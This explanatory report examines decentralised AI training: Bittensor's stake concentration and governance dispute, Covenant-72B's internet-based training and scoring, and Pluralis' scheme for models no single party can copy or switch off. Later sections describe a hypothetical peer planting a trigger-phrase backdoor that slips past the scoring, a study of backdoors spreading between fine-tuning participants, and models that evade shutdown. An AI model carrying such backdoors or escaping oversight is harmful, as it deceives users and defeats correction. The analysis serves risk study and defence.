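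The requirement for half of the stake is also an adjustable setting. According to Bittensor's page on this threshold, *kappa*, subnet owners cannot change it, but the people who govern the whole network can. If they lowered it to 45%, Dina's 0.9 would stand with only the smaller stake behind it.

### How few wallets make a majority

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied how many participants it would take to gain a majority of stake. They collected 6.66 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed at the time. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it.

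The 90% figure is high partly because it counts miners, who far outnumber validators and don't need a large stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66%. The figures also count wallets, and one person can own several, which would make control more concentrated than the figures suggest. On the other hand, a large validator may be staking tokens for thousands of delegators. They can move their tokens elsewhere, but the validator does the scoring as long as they stay.

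Lui and Sun also correlated pay with stake and with performance (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Miners' pay had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake in most subnets, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. They conclude that Bittensor mostly rewards stake and only weakly rewards quality.

This conclusion is less secure than the concentration figures. Lui and Sun measured miners' performance by trust, which Bittensor defines as the share of a miner's score that remains after clipping. A terrible miner that every validator scores at 0.01 loses nothing to clipping, so it has perfect trust even though it earns almost nothing. A weak correlation between trust and pay is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence of whether good miners earn more. The formula for miners' pay uses validators' stake but not the miner's own, so some of the correlation between stake and pay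 may come from well-paid miners who kept their earnings staked.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but their data is public and anyone can repeat the count. They propose counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a rich holder could avoid the cap by spreading tokens over many wallets, just as Ana invented eight members in the translators' club.

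The data ends on 12 February 2025, the day before a major redesign that gave every subnet its own token. Later figures measure slightly different things but also show high concentration. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) found that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the tokens in circulation. In over a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for most of a week's trading. Gaspar owns a company that sells Bittensor data and would benefit from more interest in the network, which makes these unflattering figures more believable. Some subnets are less concentrated. *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor*, published by The TAO Daily, a news site friendly to the network, mentions one where it would take 64 holders to form a majority.

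### What the market rewards

Yuma Consensus divides the money within a subnet. Before the redesign, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received, but now investors decide through their trades. Anyone can use TAO to buy a subnet's token from an automatic pool. Until November 2025, a higher token price brought the subnet more new TAO. Since then, each subnet's share has depended on how much TAO investors move into it minus how much they take out, with recent movements counting most. In theory, investors will buy the tokens of subnets they expect to succeed, and so direct money to useful work.

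However, prices are an imperfect guide to usefulness, because a small subnet's token can rise sharply without any improvement in its AI. The pool sets the price so that its TAO multiplied by its subnet tokens stays constant during a trade. If it holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, each token costs 0.1 TAO. An investor who puts in 100 TAO leaves the pool with 1,100 TAO and about 9,091 tokens, and the price rises 21% to 0.121 TAO. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise the price by only 2%. Maymin found that tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by about 1% a day. The gap roughly halved after the network halved its creation of new TAO in December 2025, as expected from this arithmetic.

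Rewarding inflows also gives subnet owners a reason not to pay miners. Miners who sell their tokens take TAO out of the subnet, which reduces its future income. Miners are supposed to receive 41% of the tokens a subnet issues, but Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of that share. It is unclear how miners in those subnets covered their costs, or how much work they did.

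Some of the largest subnets also used most or all of their revenue to buy their own tokens, which counted as inflows and brought them more TAO. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that a later change corrects for such subsidies. (Const is Steeves's online name.) Subnets still have an incentive to please investors, and fairly few investors are involved. On 1 May 2026, holders had staked only 21% of all TAO in particular subnets, while about half was in a general pool that spreads its rewards across them.

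Gaspar puts the network's own revenue, from registration and transaction fees, at $17 million a year. At March prices, the TAO issued each year was worth over $400 million. Supporters reply that investors subsidise ordinary AI companies too, and several subnets do bring in over $1 million a year. But because the subsidy is so large, a subnet's income depends mostly on what token buyers believe about it.

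### The Covenant dispute

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's 15 most valuable subnets and had used one to train Covenant-72B, a large language model, with contributors across the internet. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare as calling Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie".

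Dare's main allegation was that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate, the three people who approve upgrades to the network, and changed the network whenever he liked, without consensus. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending new tokens to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, scrapping its infrastructure, and selling tokens in large, visible amounts during arguments.

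Steeves replied the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he says in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He admitted selling some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, but said that the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, which he described as honest criticism, and had later restored that ability. He said he did not know what Dare meant about the infrastructure. He did not respond to the allegation that he controlled the Triumvirate.

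TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement and was at about $262 the next morning. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and Gaspar reports that their prices dropped by as much as 40% almost instantly. People who had bought those tokens lost money because of a decision by one company, which had no obligation to warn them.

Steeves and Dare could both be partly right about the suspended payments. A subnet's income depends on inflows, so anyone can reduce that income by selling enough of the subnet's tokens. Steeves could do this without special access, and he acknowledged that his sales had affected Covenant's income. He said he had no more privilege than a normal TAO holder, but because he is a co-founder, his sales attract more attention than most holders' sales do. One of his reasons also looks weak, since over half of all subnets were destroying miners' rewards a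 week later. That doesn't prove that he sold to punish Covenant. If the subnets had stopped running, he had an ordinary reason to sell.

Gaspar thinks many of the allegations have been dispelled and says that an AI wrote Dare's statement, which raises doubts about Covenant's motives. But a statement written by AI can still be true, and Steeves's replies, as reported by The Block, did not answer the main allegation.

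Bittensor's own documentation confirms part of it. In December 2024, the network's published rules required a proposal to win a majority in a Senate of leading validators, and then a member of the Triumvirate had to complete the process. All the Triumvirate's members worked for the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. By mid-2026 the Senate no longer existed. According to Bittensor's current *Governance* page, there is no voting on the blockchain, and upgrades and other privileged changes go through three keys belonging to the Foundation. The keyholders can change the threshold in Yuma Consensus, and an upgrade could also alter the payment rules.

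A very small group controls the network, as Bittensor openly acknowledges. Steeves's control of that group is still only alleged. He stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive in February 2026, according to The TAO Daily, but in May he presented the roadmap for changing the protocol and winding up the Foundation. This suggests that he still had a lot of influence, but it doesn't show that he could direct the other keyholders.

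Astrid Intelligence, a company with money in Bittensor, was more positive. It argued that the network had kept operating and that no single participant can disrupt its core functions, according to Morningstar's *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility*. Bittensor's survival after losing one of its best-known teams counts in its favour, but the people who can rewrite its rules, whom Dare had complained about, were still there.

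### The reforms

Steeves responded to the crisis by proposing that subnet owners lock up their tokens to keep ownership, which would give investors some warning before an owner sold out. The TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* describes the first version, which went live in late May 2026. Locked tokens earn a score called conviction, and the plan is that a rival team with enough conviction could eventually take over a subnet. Takeovers were still switched off at launch, and only the Triumvirate can switch them on, using its keys. The reform might have softened the crash in Covenant's tokens, but it does not reduce the power Dare complained about.

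A second reform would introduce voting on the blockchain. Steeves promised it by the summer, but the system was still in development when Learn Bittensor updated its *Governance Plan* on 3 August 2026. Under the plan, an approved group of up to 20 people could propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to a review body with 32 seats, half for the largest stakers and half for the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.

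The reviewers would have between one and two days to object. If they did nothing, the change would take effect. If 32 different people held the 32 seats, 17 votes would cancel a change and 24 votes in favour would put it through immediately. For the first time since the Senate's removal, people outside the Foundation could block an upgrade, and their votes would be public. But the Triumvirate could stop any proposal from reaching the reviewers. The reviewers would also get their seats through stake and token prices, so the plan would mostly move power from the Foundation to large investors and successful owners. Research on DAOs suggests that turnout is likely to be low, which would help whoever wanted the change.

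The plan also warns that the review stage will provide no extra check until the seats are filled. The network could therefore announce on-chain governance while the Triumvirate remained in charge.

### Whether anyone scores safety

A subnet's owner decides what its validators should test, and Yuma Consensus combines whatever scores they submit. An owner can therefore choose to pay for safety work, and some apparently have. The TAO Daily describes Perturb as the subnet "for Breaking AI Models", and breaking models on purpose is a standard way to find their weaknesses before someone else does. The same site reports that Chutes, the largest subnet, has adopted Halo Guard, a product from a project called Trishool.

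However, the scoring procedure doesn't require other subnets to use such tests. Validators in the translation subnet would still pay Gus for good translations even if his model also gave dangerous advice on request, because nobody asked them to check. Safety subnets also have to compete for investors like all the others. Gaspar explains that when all 128 places are taken, a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest average token price, although new subnets are protected for four months. A subnet whose safety research helped everyone but earned no revenue might struggle to keep its place.

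Suppose the owner of the translation subnet did add safety to the scoring. Ivo, a validator with 10% of the stake, discovers that Gus's model has a hidden backdoor. The other validators haven't noticed it and give Gus 0.8 and Hana 0.2. Ivo gives Gus 0 and Hana 1. Clipping lowers Ivo's score for Hana to her ceiling of 0.2, so Gus's share of miners' pay falls only from 80% to 78%. Under the maximum penalty, Ivo earns about 2% of validators' pay, but would have earned 10% by agreeing with the others.

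If Ivo can quickly convince the others, he will profit from his early bond with Hana, which is how Bittensor is designed to reward discoveries. This could work for a flaw that anyone can reproduce in a few minutes. But if the flaw is a backdoor that is hard to demonstrate, Ivo would lose money every 72 minutes while he tried to persuade them, and a validator in his position might prefer to keep quiet. Delegators could make this worse by moving their tokens to a validator who earns more.

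Even if all the validators agreed with Ivo, they could only stop paying Gus. The Triumvirate could change the rules to cut off the whole subnet, but the model would still be on Gus's own computer. He would lose his income from Bittensor but could look for customers elsewhere. Similarly, when Covenant left, Dare said that its work on decentralised training would continue outside the network.

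## Covenant-72B: a large model trained over the internet by anyone who joined

Covenant-72B is a large language model that Covenant AI built on one of its Bittensor subnets before leaving the network in April 2026. Strangers did most of the training on their own machines. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and earn tokens for useful work, and at least 70 participants did. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the largest of its kind in both computing power and model size.

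Vance-Law and Bligen found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated. If strangers could do it over the internet, a head of government could no longer control the most powerful AI by seizing a few buildings. Covenant-72B is a good indication of how far they are from training at that scale.

### Why training usually needs one data centre

At each step of training, a language model predicts the next word in many passages, and the software calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Thousands of chips usually share this work. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different passages. The groups must combine their adjustments before the next step so that the copies stay identical.

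Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that data centres manage this with connections that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits, about a thousand times less.

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights. At 32 bits per adjustment, a full set of adjustments comes to 291 gigabytes, which would take almost six hours to upload at 110 megabits a second, the speed Lidin and colleagues give. Computing one step took only about 40 seconds. The run had roughly 186,000 steps, so pooling adjustments after every step would have required about 125 years of uploading. A similar calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion weights on a household connection.

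Machines also break down. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Avraham and colleagues. Meta owned the chips, so its engineers could replace a faulty one and restart from a saved copy of the model. On a public network, people can switch off their machines at any time, so software that waits for every machine would make little progress.

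### Thirty steps alone

The participants in Covenant's run, known as peers, pooled their work much less often. Each peer had a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. It then uploaded a compressed summary of how its weights had changed. The peers downloaded one another's summaries and applied the average, which made all the copies identical again.

The method is called SparseLoCo, and Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, set it out in four lines:

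Δ = θ − θ′

S = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e′ = βe + Δ − S

θ(next) = θ − α × (average of S over all peers)

θ stands for the weights at the start of a round and θ′ for one peer's weights after its 30 steps. Δ is the peer's change with the sign reversed, which is why the last line subtracts. The peer multiplies e, the changes it held back in earlier rounds, by β (0.95) and adds the result to Δ. Top-k keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, and Q rounds each of these to one of four values. The peer sends the result, S, and carries everything else into the next round as e′. The last line applies the average to the shared model, and α sets how strongly.

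In full, 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each take up 131,072 bits. The summary uses 2 bits for each of the 64 values and 12 more for that value's position, or 896 bits in total, which is about 146 times smaller.

Throwing away over 98% of the changes sounds reckless, but most of them get another chance. Suppose that Jana's model has only three weights and that she may send one change per round (ignoring the rounding):

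| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in round 1 | **0.50** | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Held back after round 1 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Change in round 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Round 2 plus 95% of what she held back | 0.05 | **0.156** | 0.001 |

Jana sends the numbers in bold. The change to weight 2 was too small to send at first, but the next change was in the same direction, so the total was large enough to send in round 2. The two changes to weight 3 nearly cancelled out, so she loses almost nothing by not sending them.

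Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on small models with 512 million weights. Ordinary training reached an error of 2.69 (lower is better), and each copy sent about 2,500 gigabytes of adjustments. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with under 3 gigabytes. DiLoCo, an older method that also lets copies train alone but then sends all their changes, reached 2.76. Sarfi and colleagues think the held-back changes help because they build up in directions that stay useful over many rounds. When they sent a random 3% of the changes instead of the largest 3%, the error rose to 2.98.

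Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant's run spent 70 seconds exchanging summaries for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model from the company Prime Intellect, needed 8.3 minutes for every 38 minutes of computing.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's connection speeds. A summary of this model is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it at 110 megabits a second would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes, which are eight times larger. The peers would then have had connections of around 4 gigabits a second, which are normal for a rented server but rare in a home.

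### Scoring strangers' work

Paying strangers for training gives them a reason to fake it. Covenant AI's answer was Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced with a smaller model. A validator takes a peer's contribution, applies it to a copy of the model and checks whether the model gets better at predicting text:

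score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − cS, D)

L is the model's error on D, a random sample of the training text, and c is a small number that keeps the test step short. If the error is 2.500 before the validator applies Jana's contribution and 2.499 after, Jana scores 0.001. Random noise would probably make the predictions worse and get a negative score.

The validator doesn't have time to test every peer, so it tests a few at random each round. Because these scores vary a lot from round to round, it uses them to update a running ranking, much as a chess federation updates players' ratings after a tournament. It also runs quicker checks on far more peers each round to see whether a contribution arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the peer's copy of the model still matches its own.

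Copying is harder to catch because every peer can see the others' uploads. Karl could download Jana's contribution, submit it as his own and get a good score without doing any training. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer particular passages to train on. Jana's contribution should reduce the error more on her passages than on random text, because it came from training on them, but it will have no such advantage on Karl's passages. If Karl keeps submitting copies, the comparison will favour him about half the time by chance, so his average will stay near zero. The 2025 version of Gauntlet multiplies this average by the ranking, so Karl's score would also be close to zero.

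That version also squares scores before dividing the rewards, which discourages people from posing as several peers. In a simplified example, someone with ten chips who enters as one peer might score 10 and receive 100 shares, but entering as ten peers with one chip each would earn only 10 shares in total. Squaring removes the temptation to invent extra members that Ana had under quadratic voting in the translators' club, but it also pays large participants disproportionately well.

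In each round of the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted work and the validator accepted an average of 16.9, with a maximum of 20. Because of this surplus, a replacement was usually ready when a peer left. Gauntlet also scaled each contribution towards a typical size before averaging, so that no peer could dominate the average by submitting very large values.

### How good the model is

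By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each text token (a word or part of a word, not a tradable token). About two of these make a prediction, and four work out how to adjust the weights. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion text tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³, operations.

The table applies this formula to the models that Lidin and colleagues compare. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

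| | Weights (billions) | Text tokens (trillions) | Operations | Who could train it | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | One organisation | 65.5% |
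| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | One organisation | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is far ahead of the two earlier internet-trained models. It also slightly beats LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as much text. However, LLaMA-2-70B scores higher on five of the other six tests in the comparison, by up to 5.4 percentage points.

The lead on MMLU also came entirely from the end of the run. The model scored 62.5% before Covenant AI switched from ordinary web pages to a curated mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The mixture raised the score to 67.1%, though it made up only 1.3% of the training text. This is a common and legitimate way to finish training, but it means that the comparison with Meta's model depends heavily on the choice of text and is weak evidence about whether training over the internet reduces quality. Sarfi and colleagues'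 small models are better evidence, because only the training method differed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". That is a considerable achievement for a first attempt at training a model of this size with unvetted strangers.

### What stayed central

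Each peer had to hold and train a whole copy of the model, which required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting them cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026 and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz's company is building a rival system on another Bittensor subnet, but the total cost supports the complaint. At 21 minutes a round, the run's 6,190 rounds would take about 91 days, so a peer who stayed throughout would have paid roughly $109,000 at that price. Token rewards would have covered some or perhaps all of this, but most people can't pay that much up front.

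Lidin and colleagues got the figure of 70 participants by counting registrations on the blockchain. They call it a lower bound because a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one person can also own several registrations, so there may have been fewer than 70 people or companies.

The peers also depended on a few shared services. All their summaries passed through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a commercial internet company. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 paper that this ties the system to one provider's reliability. Cloudflare could presumably have halted the run by closing the accounts. A validator running Covenant AI's software decided whose work went into the model. In the 2025 version, peers followed the list published by the validator with the most stake, and Lidin and colleagues said later versions could spread this job more widely.

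Covenant AI made the decisions about the model itself, including its design and training text, and changed the training plan twice during the run. When fewer peers joined than expected, it lengthened the schedule by keeping the size of the training steps constant for a while. Later, when progress stalled, it cut α from 1 to 0.65. These were sensible technical decisions, and token holders voting on them would probably have decided more slowly and no better. Still, the peers had no formal say. Their only real influence was that they could leave, which did force the change of schedule.

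After the peers had finished, Covenant AI alone trained the model on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and solved problems, to turn it from a predictor of web pages into a chat assistant. Developers normally use this stage to teach a model how to treat people's requests, including which ones to refuse. So although strangers supplied most of the computing, one company shaped the assistant's behaviour, as it would have in its own data centre.

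### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also roughly 1,000 times the estimate for Covenant-72B. Clark compares the 160 or so chips used for Covenant-72B with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for a modern frontier model.

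Covenant-72B may not have been the largest decentralised run even in its own category. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier runs used between 0.6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations, and the top of that range is slightly above Covenant-72B's total. The version of Psyche Consilience in the table used about 2.9 × 10²³, but its developers were still training it.

Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both trends continued, but it doubts that the faster trend can last that long. It considers gathering enough chips a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because developers can still combine several ways of sending less data.

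Epoch AI uses two precedents to judge how many chips a public network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest project of this kind so far. At its peak speed it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, run equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been at the frontier in late 2025. The comparison suggests that people can contribute far more hardware when they are paid than when they volunteer. However, miners bought their machines to mine bitcoin, and people would need a similar reason to buy expensive AI chips for a training network.

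Adding peers also brings diminishing returns. In one of Sarfi and colleagues' experiments, the lowest error rose from 2.78 with 8 copies of the model to 2.88 with 32, with the same total amount of training text. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants using DiLoCo would need six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same quality.

The decentralised runs that followed were larger in some respects but used less computing:

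- Cruz's Orion-100B had 100 billion weights, but it learned from only 1.1 billion text tokens over two days before the team stopped it to save money. That comes to about 700 times fewer operations than Covenant-72B. It ran on 48 chips in five American data centres and was not yet open to strangers.
- Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, which is much closer to the popular idea of decentralised AI. It took about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computing.
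- After Covenant AI left Bittensor, a project called Teutonic took over its subnet. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* announced a model with 30 billion weights within a month and one trillion as the long-term target. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, the competition ran for 70 days, until August 2026, and produced a model with 10 billion.

Marin, an academic project run in the open, uses far more computing than any of these without decentralising its training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that publishes its code and progress live. The model uses 23 billion weights at a time and trains on 18 trillion text tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. A foundation set up by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing. For someone who mainly wants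 outsiders to be able to inspect how a large model is made, Marin could provide that sooner than a blockchain, but it would mean depending on a wealthy donor.

A 1,000-fold gap is discouraging for anyone worried about extreme concentration of power, because a network this far behind couldn't stop a company or president with the strongest models from using them. Clark does imagine many models trained this way running on personal devices, while the most powerful ones stay in the cloud.

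Decentralised training could weaken regulation long before it reaches the frontier. Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that regulators can find a large training run by looking for a large data centre. Epoch AI points out that this works less well for training over the internet, because each participant has only a small share of the run's hardware. A regulator looking for data centres could easily miss twenty customers who had each rented eight chips. For now this affects only models well behind the frontier, but as training methods improve, 10²³ operations produce a more capable model each year.

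### What the score cannot detect

Gauntlet tests fairly well whether a contribution helps the model predict text, but it was not designed to test what else the contribution teaches. Suppose Jana wants the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase. She trains properly on her assigned passages and mixes in a few hundred examples containing the phrase. The validator then tests her contribution on ordinary text, where the phrase almost never appears. The error falls about as much as it would for an honest peer, so Jana gets a good score and earns her tokens.

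The extra examples wouldn't break Gauntlet's rules. Lidin and colleagues let peers use additional text and adjust their methods so that they compete to find better ways to train. A system that repeated each peer's calculation exactly could catch Jana, but it would also rule out those improvements and cost far more to run.

Jana might not succeed. The network averages her changes with those of up to 19 others, and compression removes small changes, so she might need to keep trying for many rounds. But Lidin and colleagues' 2025 paper says the system's remaining risks include malicious peers whom the scoring fails to detect, and a single harmful contribution that gets in before the validator can lower its sender's rank.

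Experiments on a related kind of training show that one participant can plant a hidden behaviour in other participants' models. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants adapt a finished model together by exchanging small add-ons with their neighbours. One participant trained its own copy to refuse any request containing a secret trigger. The behaviour spread to neighbours who had never seen a poisoned example, and the attack worked on their models 48–63% of the time. A defence in the same paper, which lets participants reject suspicious add-ons, cut the rate to at most 2.2%. A similar defence might work for a network like Covenant's, but training a model from scratch is a different setting, and Gauntlet's published checks do not include one.

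The published test results also don't show how the finished assistant handles dangerous requests. They cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. An assistant that follows instructions well is more useful both to an honest user and to someone planning a crime, so a high score on following instructions is not evidence of safety.

Covenant AI released the weights, including intermediate versions saved during training, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Researchers can therefore search the model for backdoors and try to work out when one appeared, which they can't do with most companies' models. If they found one, Covenant AI could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the original.

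## Pluralis: a model that no single party can copy or switch off

Every peer that trained Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model, and anyone can now download one. Pluralis Research, founded by Alexander Long, wants to train models that nobody has a complete copy of. Many peers would each hold one piece, and they could run the model only by working together. Pluralis calls this Protocol Learning. No single party could switch such a model off, which Long considers the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning.

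### Why nobody may have a copy

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) set out to create an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies and left safety to later posts. He took up safety that December in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), which presents the plan as an alternative to both companies' private models and open-weight ones. He doesn't expect companies to keep spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models and then giving them away.

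Under Protocol Learning, people who contribute computing power to train a model earn shares in it in proportion to their contribution. Anyone who wants to use the model needs credentials that come with the shares, and shareholders can pass these credentials on to customers. The shares are valuable only if people can't get the same model elsewhere. A thief with a complete copy could run it in one data centre, which costs less than running it across the internet, and undercut the people who contributed to its training. Long therefore requires that nobody can extract a usable copy with less computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch.

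Language models are fairly easy to split because their layers work in sequence. One peer can run the first few layers and pass the results to a peer that holds the next few. Because each peer holds only some of the layers, smaller machines can take part. Long told Fortune (2025) that most other projects require every computer to download the whole model, which limits the model's size. A Covenant-72B peer needed eight data-centre chips, whereas a Pluralis peer can join with one good gaming card.

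### Ten pieces with twenty holders each

Suppose a company cuts a model into ten pieces and gives each piece to 20 different peers, 200 in all. Every request passes through one holder of each piece. Anyone who wants to copy the model needs help from ten peers, one for each piece. To stop it, someone would have to get all 20 holders of the same piece to switch off. If 190 peers left and the remaining ten each held a different piece, the model would still run, though slowly.

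Suppose that each peer has the same chance, w, of helping Lena, and that the peers decide independently. The chance that she finds at least one helper for every piece is

(1 − (1 − w)²⁰)¹⁰

If w is instead each peer's chance of defying Marco, the same formula gives the chance that the model keeps running, because running it also requires one holder of each piece.

| Each peer's chance of helping Lena, or of defying Marco | Chance that Lena gets a copy, or that the model keeps running |
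|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | over 99.99% |

Marco could persuade four peers in five and still have only an 11% chance of stopping the model. The company could make the model more reliable by giving each piece to 40 peers, but at w = 20% this would raise Lena's chance of success, as well as the model's chance of survival, from 89% to 99.9%.

Real peers would not decide independently. If all 20 holders of one piece rented their machines from the same cloud company, Marco might need to persuade only that company. But where the peers are independent, his chances are the same whether he is a dictator who wants to silence the model or an engineer who has discovered that it helps people build weapons.

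### Scrambling the pieces

Lena also has an easier option than recruiting ten accomplices. She could join as an ordinary peer, save her piece, leave, and rejoin under other names until she had collected all ten pieces. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by repeatedly changing the pieces without changing what the whole model does.

Suppose a model has only two pieces. The first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 20, so the model multiplies by 120. On Monday the holders double the 6 and halve the 20, which gives 12 and 10. On Tuesday they multiply the 12 by 5 and divide the 10 by 5, which gives 60 and 2. The model still multiplies by 120 on both days. But if Lena saved the first piece on Monday and the second on Tuesday, her copy has 12 and 2, so it multiplies by 24.

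In a real model, the holders use a large random grid of numbers and its inverse, then delete both. For a model with about 1 billion weights, the grid has about 4 million numbers, so Lena can't guess it. She could undo one round of scrambling if she held neighbouring pieces from just before and just after that round, so new peers have to wait two rounds before they get a piece.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft as roughly

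(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of rounds, p is the share of computers the thief controls, R is the number of holders per piece and S is the number of pieces. Suppose that 10,000 computers compete for the 200 places in the example, that Lena secretly controls ten of them, and that the network reassigns places at random every 30 seconds. Without scrambling, she would almost certainly collect all ten pieces within about four hours. With scrambling, her chance over a whole year is below one in a million. If 40 peers held each piece, that chance would be about a thousand times higher. And if she controlled 100 of the computers, she could expect to succeed in about a day, although the rules for rejoining would slow her down.

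In tests on two small models, 10,000 rounds of scrambling left the quality almost unchanged, as long as the holders kept high-precision copies of their pieces. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed a model by about 3%. Long and colleagues also assembled mismatched pieces of a model with 1 billion weights. The result was no better than an untrained model, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch. That would be very expensive for a large model, but it falls short of the standard Long set in 2024. All these tests were simulations on single machines.

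Scrambling does not protect the model against ten holders who cooperate at the same moment, because their pieces fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. A government that raided half of the peers on the same night could probably assemble a copy, but it could not take the model away from the other half.

### Who controlled the models trained so far

Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a guide to the company's training system, lists three public runs:

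| | Date | Weights (billions) | Text tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 | 36.6 |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 | about 500 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 | 62.4 |

Node0 used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, according to Pluralis. Pluralis-13B tested an upgraded system in which peers pass work directly to one another, and used only about a fifth as much computing as Pluralis-8B. Pluralis-8B is the most informative of the three because the company published a detailed report on it.

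Pluralis-8B had seven pieces, and Pluralis held every one of them during the run. Only Pluralis held the first and last pieces, and it kept four machines on each of the five in between, so it could have put together a complete copy at any time. Avraham and colleagues describe this arrangement, although their summary of the system says that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Pluralis could also have stopped the run by switching off the eight machines that held the first piece. The published settings don't include any scrambling.

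Pluralis also decided who could take part. The company let only about 60 of the 330 contributed machines join at once and turned away two thirds of the 612 internet addresses used to apply. A central service checked each machine and its software and issued a credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a machine by not renewing its credential. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

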